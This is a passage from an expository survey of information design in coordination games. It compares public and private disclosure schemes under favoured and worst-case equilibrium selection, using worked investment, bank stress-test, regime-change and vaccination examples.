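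Competition threatens partial disclosure of either kind. Das and colleagues point out that if one app withholds information for the common good, a rival can attract its users by telling them more. Each user gains by switching, but if all switch, the result is full disclosure again. Das and colleagues suggest that a stable group of competing firms might avoid this, particularly if the need for large amounts of user data keeps new firms out.

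The signal does not have to reach every driver. *Information Design for Regulating Traffic Flows under Uncertain Network State* (2019) studies two parallel routes, one of them prone to accidents, when only some travellers get the principal's message. The principal wants to limit how far traffic on one route exceeds a preferred level, and can minimise this excess if the share of travellers who get the message is above a threshold below 1. Drivers may also need time to learn how to use the information. In the laboratory experiment *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, giving all users information was counterproductive at first but made outcomes more efficient in the long run.

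## When agents may settle on the bad equilibrium: public disclosure from 2016 on

In the traffic models with many small drivers, each public signal leads to a single equilibrium flow, so the principal can predict what drivers will do. With complementarities, a signal can lead to more than one equilibrium, and the principal cannot be sure which one agents will play. In the investment game with x = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and z = 1.5, the best public scheme gives welfare of 2.5 only if the firms comply when they hear "both invest". If they settle on the other equilibrium, in which neither invests, welfare is 0.

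### What caution costs in the investment game

To rule out the bad equilibrium, the principal must make investing worthwhile even for a firm that expects the other to stay out. Let b again be the probability of announcing "both invest" in the bad state. A lone investor gains 0.5 in the good state and loses 1 in the bad one, so investing alone pays if

0.5 − b > 0.

The principal must therefore keep b below 1/2, whereas the favoured-equilibrium assumption allowed values up to 2/3. Each firm then does better by investing, whatever it expects the other to do, so both invest. Welfare is 2.1 + 0.6b, which approaches 2.4 as b approaches 1/2. At exactly 1/2, a firm is indifferent about investing alone and the bad equilibrium returns, so the principal can get arbitrarily close to 2.4 but cannot reach it.

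| Scheme | Welfare if firms play the better equilibrium | Welfare if they play the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| "Both invest" in 2/3 of bad states | 2.5 | 0 |
| "Both invest" in just under 1/2 of bad states | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Full disclosure | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The cautious scheme reduces welfare by 4% here, but the principal could lose all of it under the bolder scheme. The bolder scheme is better on average only if the principal is more than 96% sure that the firms will play the better equilibrium (2.4/2.5 = 0.96).

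The welfare lost by planning for the worst equilibrium rises with the complementarity, ε. For general x and ε, the favoured-equilibrium assumption allows investment in the bad state with probability (x + ε)/(1 − ε), while worst-case selection allows only x, because a firm that expects to invest alone does not count on the bonus. If ε is 0.25, a principal who assumes the favoured equilibrium can disclose nothing, both firms always invest, and welfare is 3. A principal who plans for the worst equilibrium gets about 2.63.

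### Two ways to judge a scheme

The favoured-equilibrium assumption gives an upper limit on what information can achieve, and it makes the problem a linear programme. It is also plausible when the agents prefer the same equilibrium as the principal, as the two firms do.

The case for planning for the worst is strongest when a failure of coordination would be a disaster, or when the agents gain from the outcome that the principal wants to prevent, as the currency speculators did. Depositors are better off if they all leave their money in a sound bank than if they all run, but each may run for fear that the others will. Inostroza and Pavan (2025), in *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, argue that policymakers who worry about bank runs typically do not trust the market to coordinate on the outcome they want. If they did, the theory would add little, because a supervisor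 could announce whether a bank would survive with everyone's support, and investors would support every bank that could be saved.

Worst-case selection can make the principal give up outcomes that the agents would have reached without help, and plain recommendations may no longer be enough. Bergemann and Morris note that the usual argument for merging signals fails when the principal cannot pick the equilibrium, because the merged signal may have a bad equilibrium that the separate signals lacked.

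### Beliefs about beliefs

Bergemann and Morris give an example in which equilibrium selection matters far more than in the investment game above. Two firms each earn x if both invest, whatever the state. If only one invests, it earns x in the good state and loses 1 in the bad state. The first firm knows the state and the second does not. Let x = 0.5 and let the good state have probability 0.1.

Under the favoured-equilibrium assumption, both firms always invest even if the principal discloses nothing. Under worst-case selection, the best public scheme always announces "invest" when the state is good and does so with probability 1/18 when it is bad. After that announcement, the second firm believes the state is good with probability 2/3, which is just enough to make investing worthwhile even if the first firm invests only in the good state. The first firm can work this out, so it invests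 too. Both firms invest 15% of the time.

Private messages raise this to 20%. The principal divides events into numbered cases. Case 1 is the good state, which has probability 0.1. Cases 2, 3, 4 and so on are parts of the bad state, each slightly less than half as likely as the one before. Together the cases have a probability of about 20%, and the rest of the time the principal announces that no case applies. When a case does apply, the principal tells the first firm that it is "1", "2 or 3", "4 or 5" and so on, and tells the second firm that it is "1 or 2", "3 or 4" and so on.

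If the first firm hears "1", it knows that the state is good and invests. If the second firm hears "1 or 2", it assigns probability 2/3 to case 1 and invests because the first firm invests in that case. If the first firm hears "2 or 3", it knows that the state is bad, but it invests too because it thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the second firm has heard "1 or 2" and will invest. The reasoning continues through all the cases. Most of these messages lead a firm to invest only because of what they imply about the other firm's message.

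*On Information Design in Games* (Mathevet, Perego and Taneva, 2020) develops a general method for such problems. When several agents receive private messages, the principal affects both their beliefs about the state and their beliefs about each other's beliefs, all of which must be consistent with the shared prior.

For each belief about the state that the agents might share, the principal first finds the best private messages and the payoff they give. These messages leave out anything that amounts to a public announcement. The principal then takes the concave envelope of the payoffs, which yields the best public signal to send before the private messages. In the example with numbered cases, the public signal reveals whether any case applies, and the principal sends private messages only if one does.

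With a single agent, the first step has no effect and the method reduces to Kamenica and Gentzkow's. Mathevet and colleagues prove that the concave-envelope result holds under various rules for selecting outcomes, so it applies to principals who plan for the worst outcome. They use it to compute the best scheme in their own investment game.

If the principal can only speak publicly, the second step is enough. In the investment game with x = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, worst-case welfare is 0 when the posterior probability of the good state is at most 2/3, and jumps to 3.2 just above 2/3 because both firms then invest. The straight line from 0 at a posterior of 0 to 3.2 at a posterior of 2/3 has height 2.4 at the prior of 1/2, which confirms the earlier result. Private invitations that reach the firms in a random order can recover some of the lost 0.1.

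### Runs, attacks and a public pass mark

In regime-change games, such as bank runs and currency attacks, an institution falls if enough agents act against it. The number needed depends on the institution's strength.

Suppose a bank has strength θ, equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 2, and a very large number of investors each decide whether to lend to it. The bank survives if the share of investors who lend is greater than 1 − θ. It fails whatever they do if θ is at most 0, and survives whatever they do if θ is above 1. In between, it survives if everyone lends and fails if nobody does. Lending yields 0.4 if the bank survives and −0.6 if it fails, and not lending yields 0, so an investor lends if the bank's chance of survival is at least 0.6.

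Without disclosure, an investor who expects nobody else to lend thinks the bank will survive only if θ is above 1, which has probability 1/3. Nobody lends in the worst equilibrium, so every bank with strength 1 or less fails. Publishing the exact strength does not help, because investors who all know that θ is 0.7 can still run.

A pass mark does help. If the supervisor announces only whether θ is above some mark t, an investor who hears "pass" gives θ > 1 a probability of 1/(2 − t), which is 0.6 when t is 1/3. With a mark slightly above 1/3, lending pays even for an investor who expects nobody else to lend, so everyone lends and every bank that passes survives. This works because the banks that pass include the strongest ones, which would survive even if nobody lent to them.

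Goldstein and Huang (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion in Coordination Games*, introduced a rule of this kind for a policymaker who wants a regime to survive. The policymaker commits to abandon the regime if its fundamentals are below a threshold. Agents who see that the regime is still standing become more optimistic and are less likely to attack. The policymaker abandons some regimes that could have survived, but Goldstein and Huang show that the rule raises the overall probability of survival.

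The policymaker has to commit to the rule because it would be tempted to break it. A supervisor who finds that θ is 0.2 would like to pass the bank, since the bank would survive if everyone lent. But if the supervisor passed every bank with a positive θ, investors would think a bank with a pass had only a 1/2 chance of surviving without their support. Runs could then return for all banks with θ up to 1.

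Investors usually also have information of their own. In a global game, each agent receives a slightly different private signal of the state, and these differences often leave only one equilibrium. Suppose that each investor's private estimate of θ is off by up to 0.1 in either direction, with all errors equally likely. If there is no disclosure, banks fail when θ is at most 0.6. An investor whose estimate is at the cut-off for lending cannot tell how many others are more optimistic, and so treats every share of lenders from 0 to 1 as equally likely. That investor therefore thinks a bank of strength θ survives with probability θ, and needs a survival probability of 0.6 to lend.

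The table gives the highest strength at which banks fail. The last row assumes that investors do what the supervisor wants.

| Disclosure | No private information | Private estimates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.6 |
| Exact strength | 1 | 1 |
| Best pass mark | 1/3 | 0.52 |
| Pass mark of 0, with trusted investors | 0 | 0 |

Private information protects some banks when the supervisor is silent, but it also limits how much the supervisor can help. The investor at the cut-off has an estimate of 0.62, so they already know that θ is between 0.52 and 0.72, and a pass mark below 0.52 gives them no new information. If private estimates become more accurate, the best pass mark moves towards 0.6 and the gain from disclosure disappears. Publishing the exact strength is worse than disclosing nothing, because it removes the uncertainty that stopped investors from running on banks with strengths between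 0.6 and 1.

### Why the best disclosure makes all investors act alike

Inostroza and Pavan look for the best public announcement when the supervisor can use any rule, not only a pass mark. Investors have private information, but the supervisor must send them all the same message. Investors then play the equilibrium in which the fewest of them lend. In the basic model, the supervisor cares about lending only because it determines whether the bank fails.

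Their first theorem is that the supervisor loses nothing by choosing a rule under which, after every announcement, either all investors lend or none do. This is obvious when investors follow recommendations, but less so under worst-case selection, because news that helps investors coordinate might help them coordinate on a run.

The proof starts from any disclosure rule and improves it. For each state and announcement, the supervisor can work out whether the bank would survive the worst response from investors, and add the result to the announcement as a "pass" or a "fail".

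After a pass, investors rule out every state in which the bank would have failed, and the relative odds of the remaining states do not change. Lending would have lost money in exactly the states they rule out, so it now looks better to every investor, and anyone who would have lent under the old rule still lends. Because lending is more attractive when others lend, this remains true at every stage of investors' reasoning about what others will do. The bank therefore survives in every state that is still possible. Every investor can deduce this, so all of them lend.

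After a fail grade, investors know that θ is at most 1, and in the worst equilibrium none of them lends. The same banks fail as under the original rule, but nobody lends to a bank that is about to fail, and nobody misses out on a profitable loan. The supervisor is as well off as before, and some investors are better off.

Investors who hear "pass" know that all the others will lend, but they must not know exactly why. Some lend because they believe that the bank would survive even if nobody else lent. Others lend only because they expect the first group to do so. If the supervisor revealed enough for everyone to agree that θ was 0.7, nobody would believe that the bank could survive without other lenders, and a run would again be possible. Inostroza and Pavan conclude that a stress test should leave no doubt about how the market will respond, without creating a consensus about how sound the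 bank is.

The result holds in many other settings, including when the number of investors is finite, when their payoffs differ, and when they reason only a few steps about one another. If the supervisor also cares about how much investors lend, the result requires that its interests not be too far from theirs.

### When "pass" or "fail" is enough

In the first theorem, the supervisor can add details to the grade. The second theorem shows that these details are useless if, for any two private signals, the higher one becomes more likely relative to the lower one as the bank gets stronger. This condition, called the monotone likelihood ratio property, holds for estimates with normally distributed errors, for example.

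Under this condition, an investor who is more optimistic than another before an announcement is still more optimistic after it. In the worst equilibrium, investors therefore lend if their signal is above some cut-off. To prevent a run, the supervisor has to ensure that, for every possible cut-off, an investor exactly at the cut-off gains by lending.

Suppose a detailed rule achieves this after each of several passing announcements. If the supervisor replaces them all with a plain "pass", the gain to the investor at any given cut-off is an average of the gains after the separate announcements. Those gains were all positive, so their average is too. The same argument justifies merging recommendations, and it works here because the investor to be persuaded is always the one at the cut-off.

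Inostroza and Pavan construct an example in which the condition fails. Strength θ is again equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 2, but to lend, investors need a survival probability slightly above 1/2, say 0.52. Each receives one of two signals, L or H. H is good news overall, but its probability rises and falls several times as θ increases. If the supervisor passes every bank with a positive θ, investors with either signal give θ > 1 a probability of exactly 1/2, so all may refuse to lend.

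Now suppose the supervisor also announces whether the strength is "intermediate", between 5/6 and 7/6, or "extreme", any other positive value. After "extreme", investors with signal H give θ > 1 a probability of 8/15, or about 0.53, so they lend whatever the others do. Their loans are enough to save banks with strengths between 1/3 and 5/6, so investors with signal L give survival a probability of at least 11/15 and lend too. After "intermediate", investors with signal L give θ ≥ 1 a probability of 2/3 and lend whatever the others do. They make up at least a third of all investors, which is enough to save any bank in this range, so investors with signal H lend too.

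The supervisor can save every bank with a positive θ, which no plain pass/fail rule can do. Everyone lends after either announcement, but merging the two would bring back the run, because the investors whose willingness to lend persuades the others are different in each case. The example is better evidence that the theorem needs its condition than that real stress tests should report more than a grade, because the pattern of signals is contrived.

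### When a weaker bank should pass and a stronger one fail

Even when two grades are enough, the best rule may not be a pass mark. With private estimates, the supervisor in the example can save more banks in total by passing those with strengths just above 0.52 and those between 0.45 and 0.48, while failing those between 0.48 and 0.52. The investor who is hardest to persuade knows that θ is at least 0.52, so the grades of weaker banks do not affect that investor's decision. They do matter to investors with lower estimates, but these investors remain confident enough as long as the extra band is narrow.

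As in the dilemma with an uncertain reward, the supervisor has a limited surplus of confidence and should use it where it achieves the most. Passing a weak bank uses up a lot of the marginal investor's confidence if that investor considers the bank's strength likely, and little or none if it is far from the investor's own estimate. When investors have no private information, passing any bank that needs their help uses up the same amount, so a supervisor with even a slight preference for saving stronger banks should use a pass mark.

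Inostroza and Pavan's third theorem gives conditions under which a pass mark is best with private information. Besides the likelihood-ratio property, it requires private signals to be noisy enough that the investor who is hardest to persuade cannot rule out a bank that is beyond saving. It also requires the benefit of saving a bank to rise fast enough with its strength. For any two banks of strengths θ₀ < θ₁ that would both fail in a run, the benefit of saving the stronger one, divided by the benefit of saving the weaker one, must exceed

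p(x|θ₁) b(θ₁) / [p(x|θ₀) b(θ₀)],

where b(θ) is an investor's loss if a bank of strength θ fails and p(x|θ) is the likelihood of the signal x received by an investor on the margin. This fraction is the relative cost, in lost confidence, of passing the stronger bank.

A supervisor who only wants to minimise failures values all banks equally, and so may violate the second requirement. Inostroza and Pavan show that if private signals are also very precise, the best deterministic rule passes all banks above the no-disclosure threshold (0.6 in the example) and alternates between narrow bands of passes and fails below it. If a wide band of weak banks passed, investors with precise signals would realise that the bank was in that band and that everyone else knew it too, and could run. Narrow bands prevent this. The same reasoning applies to Goldstein and Huang's model, so their threshold is the best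 pass mark but not the best rule. A supervisor would struggle to explain to a failed bank why a weaker one passed, and the model leaves out this reason to keep a single pass mark.

Public signals are also less effective than private ones in these games. *Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation* (2022) finds that the best way to protect a regime is to tell some agents its true strength and others a slightly higher figure. In some cases this prevents every successful attack, even though public signals would be useless.

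### Repeated tests and early warnings

A single announcement has to persuade all the agents at once. Basak and Zhou (2020), in *Diffusing Coordination Risk*, study agents who act one after another without seeing what others have done. The principal divides them into J groups of equal size and, before each group acts, announces whether the regime has survived so far. They prove that, if the announcements are frequent enough, then in the only cut-off equilibrium agents ignore their private signals and never attack when the latest announcement is that the regime has survived.

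Their proof starts with the last group. Suppose that private signals are spread evenly over a range of width σ around the true strength, that the prior is flat, and that members of the group attack if their signal is below some cut-off. An agent exactly at the cut-off knows that the regime survived the last test, so its remaining strength is between 0 and some number η. All values in this range are equally likely. If the remaining strength is t, a share (η − t)/σ of the group has signals below the cut-off, and the attack has size (η − t)/(σJ). The regime falls only if t is smaller than this, which means

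t < η/(1 + σJ).

The agent at the cut-off therefore thinks that the regime will fail with probability 1/(1 + σJ), however pessimistic the cut-off is. The probability is lower if the cut-off is so high that the test tells this agent nothing. Suppose that agents do not attack when they think survival is more than 80% likely, and that σ is 0.1. With more than 40 groups, the agent at any cut-off strictly prefers not to attack. No cut-off is therefore an equilibrium, so nobody in the last group attacks. The group before it can count on this and faces the same calculation, and so on back to the first group.

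Frequent tests therefore save every regime that could survive without an attack, whereas a single pass mark cannot save all of them. A test can be as simple as checking whether a borrower has defaulted. Basak and Zhou apply the result to a borrower who must renew short-term loans. By spreading the loans over enough repayment dates, the borrower can prevent runs based only on panic. However, the required number of dates grows as lenders' private information becomes more precise, and the argument assumes that each agent acts at a fixed time.

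Early warnings apply when agents choose when to attack. Agents can't reverse an attack, but they can wait and attack later, so those who trust the principal to warn them in time have a reason to wait. Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui (2024) report in *Informational Puts* that Basak and Zhou's later work on such warnings depends on this asymmetry and on a principal who only wants to avoid a disaster. Without these features, a warning may be much less effective.

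Koh and colleagues propose a policy for a broader class of games, in which agents can revise their choices at random moments and see what others are doing. The agents have no private information, and there is at least one state in which the principal's preferred action is best whatever others do. The principal stays silent as long as enough agents take that action. If too many abandon it, the principal releases a public signal that is very likely to make everyone slightly more confident and has a small chance of making them much less confident.

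The investment game illustrates this. Suppose that the posterior probability of the good state is 0.64, which is above the threshold for investing together (0.6) but below the threshold for investing alone (2/3). If firms begin to withdraw, the principal can release a signal that moves the posterior to 0.65 with probability 3/4 and to 0.61 with probability 1/4, which keeps the average at 0.64. Further signals of this kind can carry the posterior past 2/3, where every firm invests. A firm deciding when the posterior is just below 2/3 expects others to be investing soon, so it invests too, and the same reasoning then applies at slightly lower posteriors.

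Koh and colleagues prove that this policy leaves the principal's favoured equilibrium as the only one, so in their setting the principal loses nothing by planning for the worst. The principal rarely has to say anything, because the promise to step in keeps agents from leaving. It also does not need to commit in advance, because it has no reason to break the promise later. These results rely on agents being able to reconsider often and see what others do, which may not be possible for investors in a sudden run.

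### Regime change without a committed rule

Two papers from 2025 do not assume a committed principal. In *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game*, a policymaker chooses a costly policy r, which all agents observe before deciding whether to attack. The policymaker gets the regime's strength θ minus the share of agents who attack if it keeps the regime, and 0 if it gives up the regime. Either way, it bears a cost of half the squared distance between r and the least costly policy.

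Even without an attack, keeping the regime is worth only θ, so no policymaker spends more than that. A policy that is 0.8 above the least costly one costs 0.32, so agents who see it can infer that the strength is at least 0.32. The effect is similar to that of a pass mark, but here the message is credible because weaker regimes would not spend that much. However, the policymaker uses real resources to send it.

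Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, study a contest between a government and an opposition leader, both of whom know the regime's strength. Each can spend resources to shift the average of the private signals that citizens receive, the government upwards and the opposition downwards. Some citizens always attack, and neither side knows how many. Neither side spends anything when the regime is certain to survive or certain to fall. In between, the opposition spends more if it has more to gain from the regime's collapse and if citizens' signals are more precise.

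Lukyanov and Makhmudova say that a regime on the brink of collapse refrains from propaganda. But in their solution, when a citizen's cost of attacking is half the benefit they get from a successful attack, both sides spend the same positive amount at the tipping point. The two campaigns then cancel out, so citizens' signals are centred on the truth.

The model also assumes that citizens take their signals at face value. A government can therefore make all citizens more optimistic at once. No signalling scheme can do this to agents who use Bayes' rule, because their posteriors must average to the prior. Citizens who understood the contest would try to subtract the effects of both campaigns from their signals.

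## Ordered private recommendations and the limits of naming actions, 2020–2026

In the investment game, a public scheme designed for the worst equilibrium yields welfare of just under 2.4, compared with 2.5 if the firms are assumed to play the favoured equilibrium. Private messages can recover almost half of the difference. These messages must make each firm willing to invest without relying on the other to comply, which a message that only names an action cannot do.

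### An unknown place in the queue

Suppose the principal invites the two firms one after the other, in a secret order set by a fair coin toss. A cautious firm counts on the other to invest only if the other was invited first. If the cautious firm is first, it expects to invest alone, gaining 0.5 in the good state and losing 1 in the bad one. If it is second, it expects the other to invest too, so it gains 0.6 or loses 0.9. The firm does not know its position, so on average it expects to gain 0.55 in the good state and lose 0.95 in the bad one.

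If the principal invites both firms whenever the state is good, and with probability b when it is bad, a cautious firm accepts as long as

0.55 − 0.95b > 0.

The principal can therefore choose any b below 0.55/0.95, or about 0.58. Welfare is 2.1 + 0.6b, as before.

| Scheme | Limit on b | Posterior needed for investment | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, worst equilibrium | 0.50 | 0.667 | 2.40 |
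| Ordered and private, worst equilibrium | 0.58 | 0.633 | 2.45 |
| Favoured equilibrium | 0.67 | 0.600 | 2.50 |

The ordered scheme gives the same figures as risk-dominant selection, but these figures follow from what the principal tells the firms and require no assumption about how firms choose between equilibria.

The general condition comes from Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2024), in *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, which first circulated in 2020. They study games with complementarities in which each agent either acts or does not. Let γ be a list of invited agents in order, and π(γ|θ) the probability that the principal uses that list in state θ. Write dᵢ(γ, θ) for what agent i gains by acting when only the agents ahead of i on the list act. The scheme satisfies sequential obedience if

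Σ_θ Σ_γ μ(θ) π(γ|θ) dᵢ(γ, θ) > 0

for every agent i that the principal ever invites, where the sum covers the lists that include i. The ordinary persuasion constraint has the same form, but assumes that everyone on the list acts. With complementarities, an agent gains less when fewer others act, so sequential obedience is stricter.

### Why the principal needs an order

Morris and colleagues prove that any scheme that survives worst-case selection contains such an order, whatever messages it uses. Their argument starts with nobody acting after any message. The agents then take turns to reconsider, and each switches to acting after the messages that make acting strictly better, given what the others are doing at that point. Every switch makes acting more attractive to the rest, so nobody wants to switch back, and the process leads to the smallest equilibrium.

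For each state and combination of messages, this process orders the agents who end up acting by when they switched. Each of them gained from switching when only the earlier ones had switched, so an agent's average gain over all the messages that led to a switch is also positive. This average gives the sum in the sequential obedience condition.

The converse requires a way to turn an order into messages. Simply saying "invest" does not work, because the principal always invites both firms or neither. A firm that hears "invest" knows that the other has heard it too, so the message has the same effect as a public announcement, and neither firm investing is still an equilibrium. Morris and colleagues instead give each agent a number. For the investment game with b = 0.57, the scheme works as follows:

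1. If the state is bad, the principal tells both firms not to invest with probability 0.43.
2. Otherwise, it draws a whole number m, which can be 0 or more, from a distribution so flat that neighbouring numbers are almost equally likely.
3. It tosses a coin for the order, then privately gives the number m + 1 to the firm that comes first and m + 2 to the other.
4. In one good state out of a thousand, it gives both firms the number 1 instead.

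If the distribution of m is flat enough, a firm with the number 1 is almost certain that the state is good, so it invests whatever the other firm does. A firm with the number 2 knows that the other has 1 or 3, with nearly equal probability, and that a firm with 1 will invest. It does better to invest even if a firm with 3 stays out, because the calculation is the same as when a firm doesn't know its place in the queue. A firm with 3 can then count on a firm with 2 to invest, and the same reasoning extends to every higher number.

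A firm with the number 500 knows that neither firm has the number 1 and that the other firm knows this. But if it keeps considering what the other firm thinks it thinks, it eventually has to consider the number 1, which rules out the equilibrium in which nobody invests. The numbered cases in Bergemann and Morris's example work the same way. Morris and colleagues trace the idea to the "electronic mail game" that the economist Ariel Rubinstein described in 1989.

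The construction needs at least one state in which acting is best for every agent whatever the others do, and the principal must sometimes invite everyone in that state. Otherwise, no agent would start the chain. A finite set of numbers is enough, but nobody has found the smallest set that works for these games in general.

### The programme over orders

Sequential obedience is linear in the probabilities π(γ|θ), so finding the best scheme is again a linear programme. Let w(γ, θ) be the principal's payoff when exactly the agents on list γ act. For an agent who is not on the list, let dᵢ(γ, θ) be the gain from joining everyone who is. The programme is to

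maximise Σ_θ Σ_γ μ(θ) π(γ|θ) w(γ, θ)

subject to

- π(γ|θ) ≥ 0 for every list and state, and Σ_γ π(γ|θ) = 1 for every state;
- Σ_θ Σ_γ μ(θ) π(γ|θ) dᵢ(γ, θ) ≥ 0 for every agent i, summing over lists that include i;
- Σ_θ Σ_γ μ(θ) π(γ|θ) dᵢ(γ, θ) ≤ 0 for every agent i, summing over lists that leave i out.

The last condition ensures that agents without an invitation do not want to act. Morris and colleagues show that it does not affect the optimal value if the principal always prefers more agents to act. Linear programmes cannot contain strict inequalities, so their solution may be a limit the principal can approach but not reach, such as b = 0.55/0.95.

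The programme has few constraints but a huge number of unknowns. There are 16 possible lists for three agents, 9,864,101 for ten, and about 7 × 10³² for thirty. By comparison, the ordinary programme for thirty agents has only about a billion action profiles per state.

A shortcut exists when the game has a potential, a single function Φ that changes by exactly an agent's gain whenever that agent starts to act. If Φ is 0 when nobody acts, its value when everyone acts is the sum of the agents' gains as they join one by one, in any order. In the investment game, this sum is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 in the good state and −1 − 0.9 = −1.9 in the bad state.

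Morris and colleagues call a potential convex if a group of k out of N agents never yields more than k/N of the potential of all N. This holds whenever the agents are alike and their actions are complementary. If the potential is convex and the principal invites either everyone or nobody, sequential obedience reduces to the condition that the expected potential of full participation is positive. Here that condition is 1.1 − 1.9b > 0, which gives the same limit on b as before.

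If the principal's payoff has the same property, some scheme that invites everyone or nobody is optimal. The investment game meets this condition. In the bad state, total welfare is 0.5 if one firm invests and 1.2 if both do. In the good state, it is 2 if one firm invests and 4.2 if both do. No scheme can therefore guarantee more than about 2.45.

### Firms with different costs

This result is more surprising when the agents differ. In Morris and colleagues' main example, investing costs one firm 7 and the other 8. A firm that invests earns 9 if the state is good, plus 3 if the other firm also invests. The state is equally likely to be good or bad, and the principal wants as many firms as possible to invest. The table gives the expected number of investing firms under the best scheme of each kind.

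| | Public signals | Private signals |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured equilibrium | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Worst equilibrium | 1.29 | 1.5 |

Under the favoured-equilibrium assumption, the low-cost firm always invests in the best private scheme, while the high-cost firm invests in every good state and four-fifths of the bad ones. This scheme is fragile because the low-cost firm has no information and would expect to lose 2.5 by investing alone.

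Under worst-case selection, the principal should invite both firms or neither, even though their costs differ. It invites both in every good state and in almost half of the bad ones. It compensates for the difference in costs by putting the low-cost firm first in the order two-thirds of the time. Private messages add 0.21 firms under worst-case selection but only 0.1 under the favoured-equilibrium assumption.

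### Saving banks with a queue

The gain can be larger when there are many agents. In the earlier bank example, the bank's strength θ is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 2. The bank survives if the share of investors who lend is above 1 − θ, and investors lend only if the probability of survival is at least 0.6. When investors had no private information, the best public pass mark saved only banks with strengths above 1/3.

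Now suppose that the supervisor invites all investors to lend to any bank with a positive θ, and gives each a number that does not reveal their place in a random queue. An investor who expects only those ahead in the queue to lend thinks that a bank with strength θ between 0 and 1 survives with probability θ, because every place is equally likely. These probabilities average 1/2. Banks with strengths between 1 and 2 are equally common and always survive, so the investor puts the overall probability of survival at 3/4 and lends. The supervisor saves every bank that lenders can save, as it would if it could choose the equilibrium.

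In a companion note, Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2022) show that numbers are unnecessary in large populations of identical agents, where simple signals like those in global games can also achieve the best outcome.

These gains disappear if agents pool all their messages, because any private scheme then becomes a public one. Morris and colleagues show that a principal who must allow for the most damaging way of sharing information can do no better than a public signal. Welfare in the investment game would return to 2.4, and the bank's pass mark would return to 1/3.

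A principal may also want to exclude equilibria in which too many agents act. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi's (2024) *Supplement to "Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games"* shows that this also requires the mirror image of sequential obedience. There must be an order in which agents stop acting, each willing to stop while expecting only the earlier ones to have stopped. This condition does not lower the best payoff of a principal who always prefers more agents to act. For games with more than two actions, Morris and colleagues prove that a version of sequential obedience is necessary but show that it is sufficient only in a special case.

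### Score, sort and threshold

Farhadi and Chli (2026), in *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities*, present the solution for convex games as an algorithm. Their N agents all have the same gain from acting, which rises with the share of others who act. For each state, let F(θ) be the potential when everyone acts and V(θ) the welfare. The algorithm has three steps:

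1. Give each state the score F(θ)/V(θ).
2. Sort the states from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Invite everyone in the states at the top of the list, and continue downwards until the expected total of F falls to zero. In the state where this happens, invite everyone with the probability that makes the total exactly zero. Below it, invite nobody.

As in the dilemma with an uncertain reward, good states create more incentive than the agents need, and the principal uses the excess in the bad states that give the most welfare per unit of incentive. The rule already appears in Morris and colleagues' theorem about convex games. It is fast to apply because sorting M states takes time proportional to M log M, regardless of the number of agents.

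Farhadi and Chli illustrate it with three people who each decide whether to be vaccinated. The case for vaccination is equally likely to be strong or weak. The table shows one person's gain from vaccination, which depends on how many of the others are vaccinated.

| State | No others | One other | Both others | Sum (F) | Welfare if all are vaccinated (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.9 | 1.95 | 12 |
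| Weak | −1 | −0.95 | −0.9 | −2.85 | 6 |

The scores are 0.1625 and −0.475. The principal therefore recommends vaccination to everyone with certainty in the strong state and with probability 1.95/2.85, or about 0.684, in the weak state. Expected welfare is 6 + 0.684 × 3, or about 8.05.

Under the favoured-equilibrium assumption, the principal would always recommend vaccination, and predicted welfare is 9. Each person is just willing to comply if the others do, because the expected gain from vaccination is 0.9/2 − 0.9/2 = 0. But a person who expects the others to refuse would lose 0.3 on average by being vaccinated, so everyone refusing is also an equilibrium, and welfare is then 0.

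Announcing the 0.684 rule publicly also fails. After the announcement, the probability of the strong state is about 0.59, and the only person vaccinated would expect to lose about 0.17, so nobody is vaccinated in the worst equilibrium.

The comparison overstates the value of ordering, since a cautious principal would not use 0.684 in public. If the principal publicly recommends vaccination in the weak state with probability just below 0.4, vaccinating is worthwhile even for someone who expects to be the only one to do so, and welfare is about 7.2. The ordered scheme therefore raises welfare by about 0.85 over the best public scheme.

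| Scheme | Chance of recommending vaccination in the weak state | Welfare in the best equilibrium | Welfare in the worst equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always recommend | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.684 rule, public | 0.684 | 8.05 | 0 |
| 0.684 rule, ordered and private | just under 0.684 | 8.05 | 8.05 |
| Cautious public rule | just under 0.4 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Full disclosure | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Farhadi and Chli describe the ordered scheme as private invitations in a random order. When people choose without seeing what others have done, the scheme works only if the invitations also include something like the queue numbers. A person told only "vaccinate" would know that the other two had been told the same, and all three could still refuse.

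The all-or-nothing form depends on the assumption about welfare. In the example, welfare is proportional to the vaccinated share raised to the power 1.5, so the last vaccination adds more than the first. If the power were 0.5 instead, the principal could invite everyone in the strong state and two people, chosen at random, in the weak one. The incentives balance exactly, because the gains of the two people invited in the weak state sum to −1 − 0.95 = −1.95. Welfare would be about 8.45, while the all-or-nothing rule would still give 8.05.

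The model also assumes that people benefit more from vaccination when others are vaccinated. For many diseases the opposite is true, because vaccinated neighbours make infection less likely. The example is therefore more useful for showing how the calculation works than for guiding vaccination policy.

Farhadi and Chli also study ten firms that decide whether to adopt a technology, with 100 possible levels of readiness. At an adoption cost of 2, their rule recommends adoption above a readiness level of 0.56. The favoured-equilibrium design recommends it above 0.28, but in the worst equilibrium nobody adopts. However, a lone adopter's benefit never exceeds 2 in this example, so if the cost is 2 or more, nobody adopting is an equilibrium after any message. The threshold of 0.56 therefore holds only as a limit as the cost approaches 2 from below.

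### When naming actions is enough

These games show that plain recommendations can fail a cautious principal, but not how optimistic a principal must be to rely on them. *What it is to Obey* (Whitmeyer 2026, dated 25 November) completely answers that question for games with an unknown state.

A signalling scheme may have several equilibria, each with its own payoff for the principal. Whitmeyer's principal judges the scheme by a rule that turns this set of payoffs into one number, such as the best payoff, the worst, or the average of the two. Whitmeyer assumes only that the number lies between the worst and best payoffs, and that small changes in the set produce small changes in the number. He proves that the principal can restrict itself to recommendations that agents obey, without loss in every game, if and only if the rule is to take the best payoff, which is the favoured-equilibrium assumption.

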